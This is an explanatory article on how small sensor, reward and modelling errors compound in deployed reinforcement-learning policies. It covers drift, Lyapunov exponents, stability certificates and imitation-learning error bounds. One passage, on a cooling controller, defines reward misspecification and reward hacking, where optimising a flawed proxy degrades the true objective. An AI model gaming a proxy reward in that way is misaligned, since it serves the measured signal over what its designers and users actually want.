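# How small errors compound in deployed reinforcement-learning policies, and how drift is detected

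## What a deployed policy is and how it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next. The policy is now usually a neural network. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play backgammon and Go, steer stratospheric balloons, match drivers with riders and run the cooling plants of large buildings. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) uses "deployment" to mean the step from development to operation, when a trained policy starts making decisions in the real environment.

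A deployed policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next, so even very small errors deserve attention. A slightly miscalibrated sensor or a term missing from the reward affects the system at every step, and the effects may fade, add up or multiply. For the same reason, operators want to notice early when a policy's behaviour or results have changed. Such a change is usually called drift, though the term has several meanings.

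### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, splits the world into an agent, which selects actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step t, the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, which is a single number. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in s′ after taking action a in state s.

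"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Real installations rarely meet this requirement. A policy in a building receives sensor readings, an observation o of the state, which leave out a good deal, such as how warm the concrete is or whether someone has propped a door open.

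A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Run it for one episode, from a start to an end, and the rewards combine into the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

Here T is the horizon, the number of steps over which the policy acts or is evaluated. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one with γ = 0.99, and for less than 0.003% with γ = 0.9. If the process never ends, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). People often call this sum the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. Training with a low discount factor therefore gives almost no weight to harm that builds slowly. The expected return J(π) is the average of G over many episodes, and training adjusts the policy to make it as large as possible.

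### Why a closed loop differs from a classifier

An image classifier's errors don't affect which images it receives next. If it labels a cat as a dog, the next image still comes from the same pool, so its error rate on a fair sample of that pool is a good guide to its future error rate. Statisticians call such inputs independent and identically distributed.

A policy works in a closed loop, meaning that its actions affect its later observations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how this can compound errors in programs that learn by copying an expert. One of their test problems is steering a car in a racing game. If the expert drives well, the recordings the program learns from mostly show the road from the middle. When a bad turn takes the program's car to the edge, it sees a view that is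 rare in those recordings, which makes another bad turn more likely.

Every policy has its own distribution of states, which Ross and colleagues write d_π, and changing the policy changes the distribution. When the dynamics are unknown, nobody can calculate this distribution, and the only way to sample it is to run the policy. A good score on recorded data therefore shows how the policy does in situations that another policy produced, which may be a poor guide to how it does in the situations it produces itself.

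Some classifiers also influence their later inputs. Behdin and colleagues point to research on "performative prediction", meaning predictions that influence what they predict. A spam filter that provokes spammers into new wording would create a slow feedback loop. Feedback can also help a system correct its errors. A thermostat that overshoots gets a reading of the overshoot and can adjust, which a classifier without feedback can't do.

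### A cooling controller with four faults

Suppose a policy runs the cooling of an office building. Every five minutes it receives the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the hour, then sets the temperature of the chilled water and switches a second chiller on or off. Its reward is minus the energy cost, minus a penalty for every degree the indoor temperature differs from 22°C. An episode is one day, or 288 steps. The engineers trained the policy on spring and summer weather and have not changed it since.

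The building is invented, but similar systems have been tested in real ones. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials at a university and at a mixed-use commercial building. The learned controller also worked in five-minute steps, using 50 input measurements to choose 12 settings. It used about 9% and 13% less energy than the rule-based controllers it alternated with. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sensibly counts this as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

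If a sensor reads 0.2 degrees high, the policy receives 22.2 when the room is at 22.0°C and cools a little more, so the room settles near 21.8. The energy bill rises slightly at every step, while the temperature penalty, which the software computes from the same sensor, stays at zero. The error matters more if the policy starts the second chiller whenever the reading passes 24.0. At a true 23.9, the faulty sensor reads 24.1, so the policy starts a chiller it would otherwise have left off. Plants also have rules against rapid switching. In the trials of Luo and colleagues, a chiller could not go on and off more than once every two hours. With the same rule here, one wrong reading would keep the second chiller on for the next 24 steps.

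The real plants had larger sensor errors than this. In one, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F above the sensor in the common supply pipe. The controller, which the team retrained every day, learned to request 47°F water even though the limit was 45°F, because the pipe sensor then read 45°F. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same correction would deliver water 2°F too warm until retraining corrected it. Luo and colleagues do not report that failure, though they do report that recalibration made the readings jump.

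The size of a sensor error alone is a poor guide to how much it will hurt a policy's performance. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the observations of a simulated running robot cut its return from 5,751 to 901. Noise with the same standard deviation on the robot's actions cut the return only to 3,790. The paper cautions that equal standard deviations need not mean equally strong disturbances.

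A policy can also go wrong because its reward leaves out humidity. Chilled water dries the air as well as cooling it, and warmer water saves energy but removes less moisture. If the reward covers only energy and temperature, the policy will tend to use warmer water, and the offices will turn clammy even at the desired 22°C. This fault is present from the day of installation, because it comes from the reward used in training. The true reward R is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward R̃ is the signal on which they trained the policy. Any difference between the two is called reward misspecification.

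Regret measures the damage in terms of the true reward:

regret = J(π*, R) − J(π, R)

where π* is the policy with the highest true return and π is the one in use. Say the best policy costs 90 units of energy a day, 5 of temperature discomfort and 5 of humidity discomfort, for a true return of −100. The deployed policy spends 80 on energy, 5 on temperature and 45 on humidity, for −130. Its regret is 30. On the proxy, which omits humidity, the deployed policy scores −85 and the better one −95, so anyone who compared the two by the proxy would pick the wrong one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the name reward hacking to cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor true performance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds that the proxy must have been a reasonable one to begin with; rewarding the opposite of what one wants is merely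 a blunder.

It is easy to leave something out when specifying what a policy should do. Luo and colleagues used energy alone as the reward and put comfort and safety into separate constraints, 59 on the actions and 24 on the measurements, partly because they found it very hard to get people to name penalty values. Facility managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but found it harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance.

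A change of season can put the policy in unfamiliar conditions or change the dynamics it faces, depending on what the sensors record. When the outdoor air turns cold in October, the transition probabilities stay the same if outdoor temperature is among the inputs and the building responds to given weather as it always has. The policy has only entered conditions in which it had little practice. But if the low autumn sun now shines through the south windows and no sensor records it, the same readings and the same action lead to a different next reading, so the dynamics have changed as far as the policy can observe. Wibowo and colleagues similarly count a new rule for how obstacles move as a shift, but not movement at every step under a fixed rule. Equipment also changes, as when dirt and mineral scale on the heat exchangers reduce a chiller's performance over months or years and a cleaning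 restores it at once.

The remaining fault comes from an intruder on the building's network who can alter the temperature reading by at most 0.2 degrees. The sensor fault is the same size, but the intruder can do far more harm because he chooses when to alter the reading. He waits until the true temperature reaches 23.9, adds 0.2 to the reading, which starts the second chiller, then waits for the two hours to pass and does it again. A perturbation is any unexpected change to the observation, action or dynamics, whether accidental or deliberate. A perturbation chosen to do harm is an adversarial attack. The perturbation budget is the largest change to an observation that the attacker is assumed able to make, which here is 0.2 degrees.

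### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

The office controller is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change after installation. Behdin and colleagues call this "train-then-fix". Their examples include the Go program AlphaGo and the controllers for balloons and fusion reactors. Given the same inputs, a frozen policy produces the same action probabilities in December as in June. However, engineers sometimes run a network at lower numerical precision, prune it or move it to other hardware, and any of these can alter its actions without retraining. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their comparison tests for such changes.

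Under continued training, the policy's weights change as data come in from operation. Luo and colleagues trained their controllers this way, so the policy could differ from one day to the next. Such a policy can adapt to a new season or a dirty heat exchanger. A frozen policy cannot, but engineers can test it at length before deployment and know that they are still running what they tested. Behdin and colleagues favour continued training wherever a trustworthy reward signal is still available after deployment, but they concede that a degrading sensor can corrupt that signal. This would happen in the office building, where the penalty is calculated from the faulty thermometer's readings, and more training would fit the policy more closely to the wrong temperature.

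### Three things called drift

"Drift" can mean a change in the environment, in the policy's weights, or in the situations the policy reaches.

Environment drift is a lasting change in the dynamics or inputs that a policy faces, such as the autumn sun or the fouled chiller, and it can happen even when the policy is frozen. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) uses the term "model drift" for changes in the transition probabilities or reward structure. "Model" here means the MDP, though readers from other parts of machine learning may take it to mean the neural network.

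A policy's weights drift when training continues. The policy then responds differently to the same readings, even if the building has not changed. Usage is unsettled here too. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) uses "policy drift" for a training problem that can occur before deployment, in which the behaviour that a policy samples moves away from the behaviour that the update rule assumes.

A policy's behaviour can also change while its weights and the physics stay fixed. Suppose the office controller cools a little extra every night, and after some weeks the concrete floors are colder than they ever were in training. The policy has created unfamiliar conditions through its own actions, and it now selects settings that it seldom selected before. The same thing happens on a larger scale in ride-sharing, where every match moves a driver across town and so changes which matches are possible next.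 *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "virtual" drift, in which the observations change but the best action in each circumstance does not, from "real" drift, in which the best action changes, as when touching a familiar object starts to bring punishment instead of reward.

Policy drift, in the sense most useful to an operator, is a lasting change in what a deployed policy does or achieves compared with a reference period. The definition leaves the cause open because an operator can often establish that energy use has risen lastingly well before knowing why. The operator still needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. For example, restoring last month's weights won't fix a dirty heat exchanger.

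Finding the cause from operating data is difficult, and Wibowo and colleagues leave it as an open problem. In their example of this difficulty, a robot starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and someone has mirrored the camera image. The camera shows "left" in 70% of starts both before and after, so a monitor that checked only the first observation of each run would detect no change. The robot's mirrored movements may reveal the change once it acts.

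The cooling trials had a milder version of the same problem. In one trial, the energy savings grew over the months. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data for the controller to learn from, software fixes during the trial, or autumn weather that left more room for savings may have helped. They did not compare versions of the controller because the trial was too short to run each one under a variety of outside conditions.

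## How one small disturbance grows or dies out in a control loop

The office thermometer that reads 0.2 degrees high adds the same small error at every step. Its effect on the room over a day depends on how much of the earlier error is still there when the next one arrives. Let e(t) be the gap, at step t, between the state the system is in and the state it would have reached without the disturbance. In the simplest model,

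e(t+1) = ρe(t) + d

where d is the error that each step adds and ρ (rho) is the factor by which the loop multiplies the gap it already has.

Suppose each step adds an error of d = 0.01, starting from no gap. With ρ = 0.9, the loop removes a tenth of the existing gap at every step, so the gap levels off at d/(1 − ρ) = 0.1. With ρ = 1, the loop removes nothing, so the errors add up to a gap of 1 after 100 steps. With ρ = 1.05, the gap is about 26 after 100 steps and is still growing by 5% a step. If a single disturbance creates a gap of 0.01 and no further errors are added, after 100 steps the gap shrinks to less than 0.000001 with ρ = 0.9, stays at 0.01 with ρ = 1, and grows to 1.3 with ρ = 1.05.

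The office controller behaves like the loop with ρ = 0.9 as long as it stays away from its switching thresholds. The room settles at a steady but incorrect 21.8°C.

ρ depends on the policy as well as the building or machine, so choices made in training affect it. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses a system with one state variable x and one action u, which moves to 2x + u at each step. With no action, any error doubles at each step. If training minimizes the discounted sum of x² + u², the best policy sets u to a fixed multiple of x, and that multiple depends on the discount factor γ. For γ = 0.99, ρ ≈ 0.39 and errors die out within a few steps. For γ = 0.2, ρ ≈ 1.38 and errors grow without limit. The switch from decay to growth occurs at γ = 1/3. Both policies are optimal for the objective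 they were trained on, but the steeper discount gives future errors so little weight that the best policy saves effort now and lets the error grow.

### Lyapunov exponents

A walking robot has many state variables, and the factor ρ differs from one posture to the next and from one direction of disturbance to another. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, averages it over a long run. Start two copies of the system in nearly identical states s₀ and ŝ₀, let the same policy control both, and compare the gap at step t with the initial gap:

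λ₁ = lim (t → ∞) lim (ŝ₀ → s₀) (1/t) ln(|s_t − ŝ_t| / |s₀ − ŝ₀|)

In the one-variable model, λ₁ is ln ρ, which is −0.105 for ρ = 0.9, 0 for ρ = 1 and 0.049 for ρ = 1.05.

A system with n state variables has n exponents. The dynamics stretch and squeeze a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the growth rate of one axis. The largest exponent is the growth rate of the longest axis, and the sum of all the exponents is the growth rate of the volume.

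If λ₁ is negative, neighbouring trajectories converge and the system is stable. If λ₁ and the sum are both positive, the system is unstable. In the chaotic case, λ₁ is positive and the sum is negative. The ellipsoid grows longer while its volume shrinks, and two neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially but stay within a limited region. A claim of chaos also needs evidence that the trajectories stay bounded, because the signs alone don't guarantee it. A system that doubles errors in one direction and cuts them to a tenth in another has a positive λ₁ and a negative sum, but its trajectories can still grow without limit.

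The exponents here are those of the closed loop, in which the policy reacts to the disturbance. The open-loop exponents, which describe what would happen if the policy's actions went ahead without any reaction, can be very different. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) reward agents for reaching states with high open-loop exponents. With no other reward, their simulated pendulums swing up and balance upright, where an uncorrected push does the most harm. Open-loop instability is therefore not a fault in itself, provided that the feedback works.

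### How to estimate an exponent

Nobody can run a system forever or make an infinitely small disturbance, so researchers approximate both limits. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a method that Giancarlo Benettin and co-workers published in 1980:

1. Pick a starting state and make one copy for each state variable, shifted by 0.0001 in that variable alone. The walking robot in their tests has 18 variables, so it needs 18 copies.
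2. Let the policy control the original and all the copies for 10 steps.
3. Take the differences between the copies and the original. Remove from each difference vector the part that points along the earlier ones, then record the natural logarithm of how much it has stretched.
4. Scale the vectors back to their starting length, keep their new directions, and continue from step 2.
5. After 1,000 steps, add up the logarithms for each vector and divide by 1,000. The results are the exponents.
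6. Repeat from 20 starting states and average.

Without the rescaling, the gaps would soon become as large as the system's normal range of movement and stop growing. If step 3 did not remove the overlapping parts, all the vectors would gradually turn towards the direction of fastest growth, and only the largest exponent would be measurable.

The procedure needs a simulator because nobody can rerun the same afternoon in a real office building with the concrete 0.0001 degrees warmer. It also measures only the response to tiny disturbances. A 0.2-degree error just below the office controller's chiller threshold can change the next two hours, but the estimated exponent can still be negative if the temperature seldom comes within 0.0001 degrees of that threshold.

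### High scores and chaotic movement

Young and Pugeault applied this to seven simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In Pointmass, a small mass has to reach a target. In Cartpole Balance, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in Cartpole Swingup it has to swing the pole up first. In the other four tasks, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and a two-legged "cheetah" has to run. Young and Pugeault trained policies with three algorithms: Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (TD3) and Dreamer V3, which learns a predictive model of its environment and trains the policy on predicted futures. They trained each combination of task and algorithm three times, with different random seeds. The simulations contain no randomness, so two runs of a fixed policy can differ only because of the disturbance.

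A controller that did nothing had an exponent of zero on every task. SAC and TD3 produced stable loops on Pointmass and both Cartpole tasks, while Dreamer V3 produced mild chaos on them. All three algorithms produced chaotic movement on the four walking, standing and running tasks.

Of Dreamer V3's seven policies, the two with the highest exponents would rank among the best if judged only by average return. A policy can earn at most 1 per step, or 1,000 per episode. The Walker Stand policy had an exponent of 0.1688 and an average return of 973.0, and the Walker Walk policy had an exponent of 0.1614 and an average return of 948.6.

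The exponent of 0.1614 should be a rate per environment step. Young and Pugeault print no unit, but their definition divides by t, and their procedure counts t in steps. One of their experiments supports this reading. They shifted the starting torso angle of a walker controlled by SAC by 0.0005 degrees, and its movements visibly diverged from the unshifted walker's after about 50 steps. At 0.16 per second, or per ten steps, the two would still have been moving almost identically.

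With an exponent of 0.1614 per step, a gap doubles about every ln 2/0.1614 ≈ 4.3 steps. It grows from 0.0001 to 1 in about ln(10,000)/0.1614 ≈ 57 steps of a 1,000-step episode. A sensor ten times as accurate delays this by only about 14 steps. If errors only added up (ρ = 1), the same sensor would make the gap take ten times as long to reach 1. The exponent is an average, so the gap grows faster at some points in the stride than at others. The formula stops applying once the gap is as large as the walker's ordinary movements.

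Diverging movements don't always reduce reward. Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the sequence of rewards, and on the three simple tasks it was negative for every algorithm, including Dreamer V3. Under Dreamer V3, the cart and pole never settled, but they stayed in a region where rewards are high. This is a problem mainly for someone who has to predict where the cart will be. On the walker and cheetah tasks, the reward exponent was positive too. When they varied the size of a single initial disturbance to an SAC walker, some runs kept a high total reward and others lost much of it, although the policy did well on average.

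### When a small gap changes the return

Whether a growing gap can make the return erratic depends on how the maximal exponent λ compares with the discount factor γ. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) derives the condition for systems without randomness. A disturbance of size δ causes a gap of roughly δe^(λt) at step t, and discounting multiplies its effect on reward by γᵗ. If λ is below −ln γ, the discount shrinks the effect faster than the gap grows, so the total change in return is at most proportional to δ.

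If λ is above −ln γ, that sum would grow without limit, but the gap itself can't, because the system has only so much room to move. The gap takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps to reach full size. By then the discount has reduced the weight of all remaining rewards to

γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^α, where α = −ln γ/λ

so the change in return is at most proportional to δ^α. When α is less than 1, the return can be so jagged that it has no slope at any magnification. This is what Wang and colleagues mean by a fractal landscape.

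Young and Pugeault used γ = 0.99 throughout, which makes −ln γ about 0.010. Growth of about 1% a step is enough to cross this threshold, and the growth rate exceeded it for all seven Dreamer V3 policies. On Walker Walk, α is about 0.06, so making a disturbance 100 times smaller lowers the bound on the change in return by only about 25%. The 57-step figure leads to the same conclusion, since rewards after step 57 still carry 56% of the total weight at this discount factor.

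Wang and colleagues give an example that can be worked through by hand. The state starts at or near zero, the loop multiplies it by a constant at every step until it reaches a ceiling of 1, and the cost of each step equals the size of the state. If the constant is 1.05, a start at exactly zero has no cost, while a start at 0.0001 reaches the ceiling after 189 steps. The discounted cost of that second start is about 19 with γ = 0.99 but only about 0.002 with γ = 0.9, although the state follows the same path. A heavily discounted return can therefore look smooth only because it gives little weight to the steps at which the damage occurs. To judge whether a loop is stable, engineers should look at the gap between trajectories as well as the return.

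The condition also applies to small changes in the policy's weights. To test this, Wang and colleagues slightly altered the weights of randomly initialised policies and plotted the return. For an ordinary pendulum, the curve was smooth. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, the curve grew rougher as γ rose, and they estimated α at about 0.43 with γ = 0.9. For a simulated hopping robot, the curve was almost a straight line with γ = 0.8 and completely jagged with γ = 0.99.

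Young and Pugeault slightly overstate the theorem when they write that the return is fractal above the threshold. The theorem gives a worst case. Wang and colleagues point out that if every state has the same reward, the return is perfectly smooth however chaotic the movement. They also note that the return is smooth over any finite horizon if the dynamics are differentiable, though it may still be extremely steep.

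Training algorithms usually add random noise to the actions. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that this noise smooths the jagged landscape enough for training to make progress. Too much noise also smooths away the best policy, and on a hopping task, training failed with either too little noise or too much. Engineers commonly turn the noise off for deployment, which brings the jagged landscape back.

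Noise in the environment has a similar effect. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, compare the distributions of returns from two neighbouring starting states in a noisy system. If the noise makes the probabilities of the next state change gradually enough from one state to another, the two distributions are nearly the same, and so are their averages, even though individual runs separate. This could explain how a policy earns a steady average return even though individual runs are unpredictable. The guarantee fails for a chaotic system with no noise. Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that practical systems nearly always have some noise, which seems right, but an operator would still need to check that there is enough.

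Anyone who updates a deployed policy should care how sensitive its returns are to changes in its weights. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) applied one update to trained policies, computed from different random batches of data, and measured the spread of the resulting returns. On a two-legged walking task, the standard deviation was 799 with PPO, a standard algorithm. Penalising heavy tails in the predicted returns cut it to 196, but on a running task the same penalty raised it from 265 to 413.

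### Training policies to be more stable

Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos by changing Dreamer V3's training objective. Dreamer V3's predictive model is partly random, so it can generate several different futures from the same state. They generated three at a time and penalised the policy according to how far the predictions spread apart. This spread is a proxy for the exponent, and its accuracy is limited by that of the learned model. The table shows λ₁ and average return with and without this penalty, which they call regularisation.

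| Task | λ₁, standard | λ₁, regularised | Return, standard | Return, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
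| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |

Only Pointmass became stable. On Cartpole Swingup the exponent rose by more than half. On Walker Walk a gap took about 66 steps to grow from 0.0001 to 1, up from about 57, which gives an operator only about nine more steps to notice the trouble and step in.

When random noise was then added to every observation, changes in the exponent predicted the effect of regularisation poorly. Regularisation raised the return on four of six tasks, including Cartpole Swingup, where the exponent rose. It did not raise the return on Cheetah Run or Walker Stand, although Walker Stand had the largest drop in exponent of the six. The penalty may help for some reason other than the exponent, or three seeds per task may be too few to show the relationship.

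The follow-up, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), had a larger effect. It attributes much of the chaos to rewards that cover only part of the state. For example, the reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends on the height, angle and speed of the torso, and leaves the policy free to do anything with the arms. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because Dreamer V3 was chaotic on Cartpole tasks where SAC and TD3 were stable with the same rewards.

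GIFT starts with a policy that already performs well, runs it from 128 starting states and keeps the run with the highest reward as a reference. It then replaces the original reward with one that is highest when the next observation matches the next point on the reference run, and continues training. Since the match covers every observed variable, the policy earns more reward by controlling all of them.

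For SAC on the humanoid walking task, the exponent fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, while the return rose from 919.6 to 939.7. A gap of 0.0001 would now take about 2,700 steps to grow to 1, instead of about 48, and an episode lasts only 1,000 steps. The exponent is still positive, so the loop is technically unstable, but this hardly matters within one episode.

Young and Pugeault say that GIFT lowered the exponent about tenfold for both SAC and PPO, but their figures support this only for SAC. For PPO, the reductions ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.2-fold, and on Walker Walk the exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526, well within the uncertainty. PPO also never learned the humanoid tasks, earning less than 84 out of 1,000, yet its exponents there were around 0.01. A low exponent means little when a policy fails at its task, since even the do-nothing controller had an exponent of zero. The exponents in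 the two papers aren't directly comparable because the GIFT paper used a different calculation method and simulator version.

Andrejev (2026), in *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward*, uses the exponent itself as the reward. The task was to keep a pendulum upright by moving its pivot up and down. The agent found the oscillation that physicists already knew would do this, and also damped the remaining swing. However, a single pendulum is a much simpler system than a humanoid robot.

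### Guarantees of stability

An estimated exponent is an average over simulated runs, which may miss a dangerous state. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, instead calculate the fastest rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate over T steps, for every starting state on a grid. If σ is the largest such rate in a convex region, two trajectories that start there δ apart are at most δe^(σT) apart after T steps. With σ = 0.16 and T = 20, the gap can grow about 25-fold, so an engineer who can tolerate a final gap of 0.1 must keep the initial gap below 0.004.

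A high rate can be desirable next to an obstacle, where it can mean that the policy steers firmly away on either side. Nasir and Zenati count it as a safety margin there. The bound is sound, but a grid can miss a sharp peak between two of its points, making the calculated σ too low. The number of grid points also rises steeply with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10³⁶ for the 18 variables of the walker.

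The classical way to prove stability without simulating every starting state is to find a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Because V keeps falling, the system must settle at the target, as a ball rolling into a bowl settles at the bottom. Such a function is hard to find for a neural-network policy, which may briefly move away from the target in order to reach it, as when a cart backs up to swing a pole. Long and colleagues require only that a weighted average of V over the next several steps be lower than its current value. They build V from the policy's own estimate of future cost plus a correction learned by a second network, and they report certifying policies on standard simulated tasks.

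Their one-variable system shows how much the looser condition helps. The loop is stable for every discount factor above 1/3, but the classical method they compare against can prove this only above 0.81. Averaging over two steps lowers that limit to 0.62, and more steps bring it closer to 1/3. An engineer who fails to find a certificate therefore can't conclude that the policy is unstable. The definition assumes a fixed target state at which the system can rest, which suits a balanced pole or a room at 22°C but not a robot that has to keep walking.

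## How small errors at every step add up to lost reward

The disturbances described so far, such as a faulty thermometer or a push, came from outside the policy, but a policy also makes mistakes, and each one can lead it into a situation where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers have worked out the lost reward most fully for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert and a mistake is any action that differs from the expert's. The same arithmetic applies to a policy trained by reward if it is compared with the best possible policy instead of an expert.

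Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Engineers record the states an expert visits and the actions it takes, then train the policy to predict the action from the state, much as a classifier predicts a label.

### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits over T steps. After one mistake, the policy may be in a state missing from the expert's recordings, where it could be wrong every time. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on the regret that grows with the square of T.

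The bound follows from asking when the first mistake happens. Let ε_t be the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert at step t if the expert has been in control until then. Before its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert could have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. From then on the policy can lose at most 1 per step for the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Since the ε_t average to ε, they sum to Tε, and

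extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T²ε

One factor of T counts the steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps it can spoil.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 1,000, the most an episode can lose. The true worst case is milder. If each step has an independent 0.001 probability of a mistake, and the policy loses 1 unit of reward at every step from the first mistake on, about 63% of episodes contain a mistake and the average loss is 368. Ross and colleagues cite a similar example from sequence prediction, where a program predicts each output from the one before. A program that makes one mistake in 1,000 predictions when given the correct previous output can make about 284 in 1,000 when it uses its own previous output instead.

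### DAgger and recoverable mistakes

The loss is much smaller if mistakes are easy to undo. Let u be the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road, the expert steers back within a second or two, so u is small. Beside a cliff, u can be all the reward for the rest of the trip.

To see what this does to the total, imagine a series of T + 1 drivers. The expert drives the whole way in the first run. In the next run the policy drives for one step and the expert does the rest, then the policy drives for two steps, and so on until the policy drives the whole way. Each run differs from the one before in a single action, in a state that the policy reached by itself. If the policy and the expert agree there, the change costs nothing, and if they disagree it costs at most u. So a policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction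 ε of the states *it* visits has

extra cost ≤ uTε

With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and u = 1, this bound is 1, compared with 1,000 for the quadratic bound. If a mistake takes ten steps to undo and each step loses 1 unit of reward, the bound is 10. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

The comparison of 1,000 with 1 flatters the second bound somewhat, because ε has changed its meaning. The first ε is an error rate on the expert's states, which the recordings supply. The second is an error rate on the policy's own states, which they don't. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method Ross and colleagues proposed for making the second rate small:

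1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy run, and ask the expert what it would have done in each state the policy reached.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
4. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" proves that after roughly uT rounds of DAgger, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost over the expert of at most uTε plus a constant. Here T is the number of steps in the task, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. ε is the error of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on all the states collected during training. It can be well above the error on the expert's demonstrations alone, because the policy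 must also handle the unusual states that earlier policies reached through their mistakes.

In the racing game, behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle because the planning program it copied always jumped from some distance away and so never showed how to get unstuck. DAgger had a much smaller effect on reading handwritten words, where it raised the accuracy per letter from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, only the previous letter feeds into the next prediction, so an early error has little effect on later ones.

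DAgger's drawback is that it takes a lot of the expert's time. For the office controller, an operator would have to say what they would do in thousands of unfamiliar combinations of temperature and time of day.

### When the horizon hardly matters

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Two policies can both average 0.001 errors per step but distribute their mistakes differently. One might make a single mistake in every thousand-step episode, while the other might copy the expert perfectly in 999 episodes and be wrong throughout the thousandth. The second policy loses at most 1 unit of reward per episode on average, because only one episode in a thousand can go wrong.

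Foster and colleagues therefore bound the difference between whole episodes. They train with the logarithmic loss, which rewards the policy for giving a high probability to each action the expert took. Probabilities multiply along an episode, so adding up their logarithms gives the log-probability of the expert's entire sequence of actions. Standard theory of maximum likelihood then limits how far the policy's distribution over episodes can be from the expert's. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, the regret is at most of the order of

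R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the training can choose from, and n is the number of recorded episodes. T does not appear. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the regret grows in proportion to T. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 then multiplies the recordings needed for the same total loss by 10, where the older bound multiplied them by 100.

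The result requires that one of the available policies match the expert exactly, which theorists call realizability, and that the policy use the same weights at every step. If each step had its own policy, log|Π| would grow with T and the quadratic bound would return. For experts that choose at random among several actions, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case when the reward at each step can be as high as 1.

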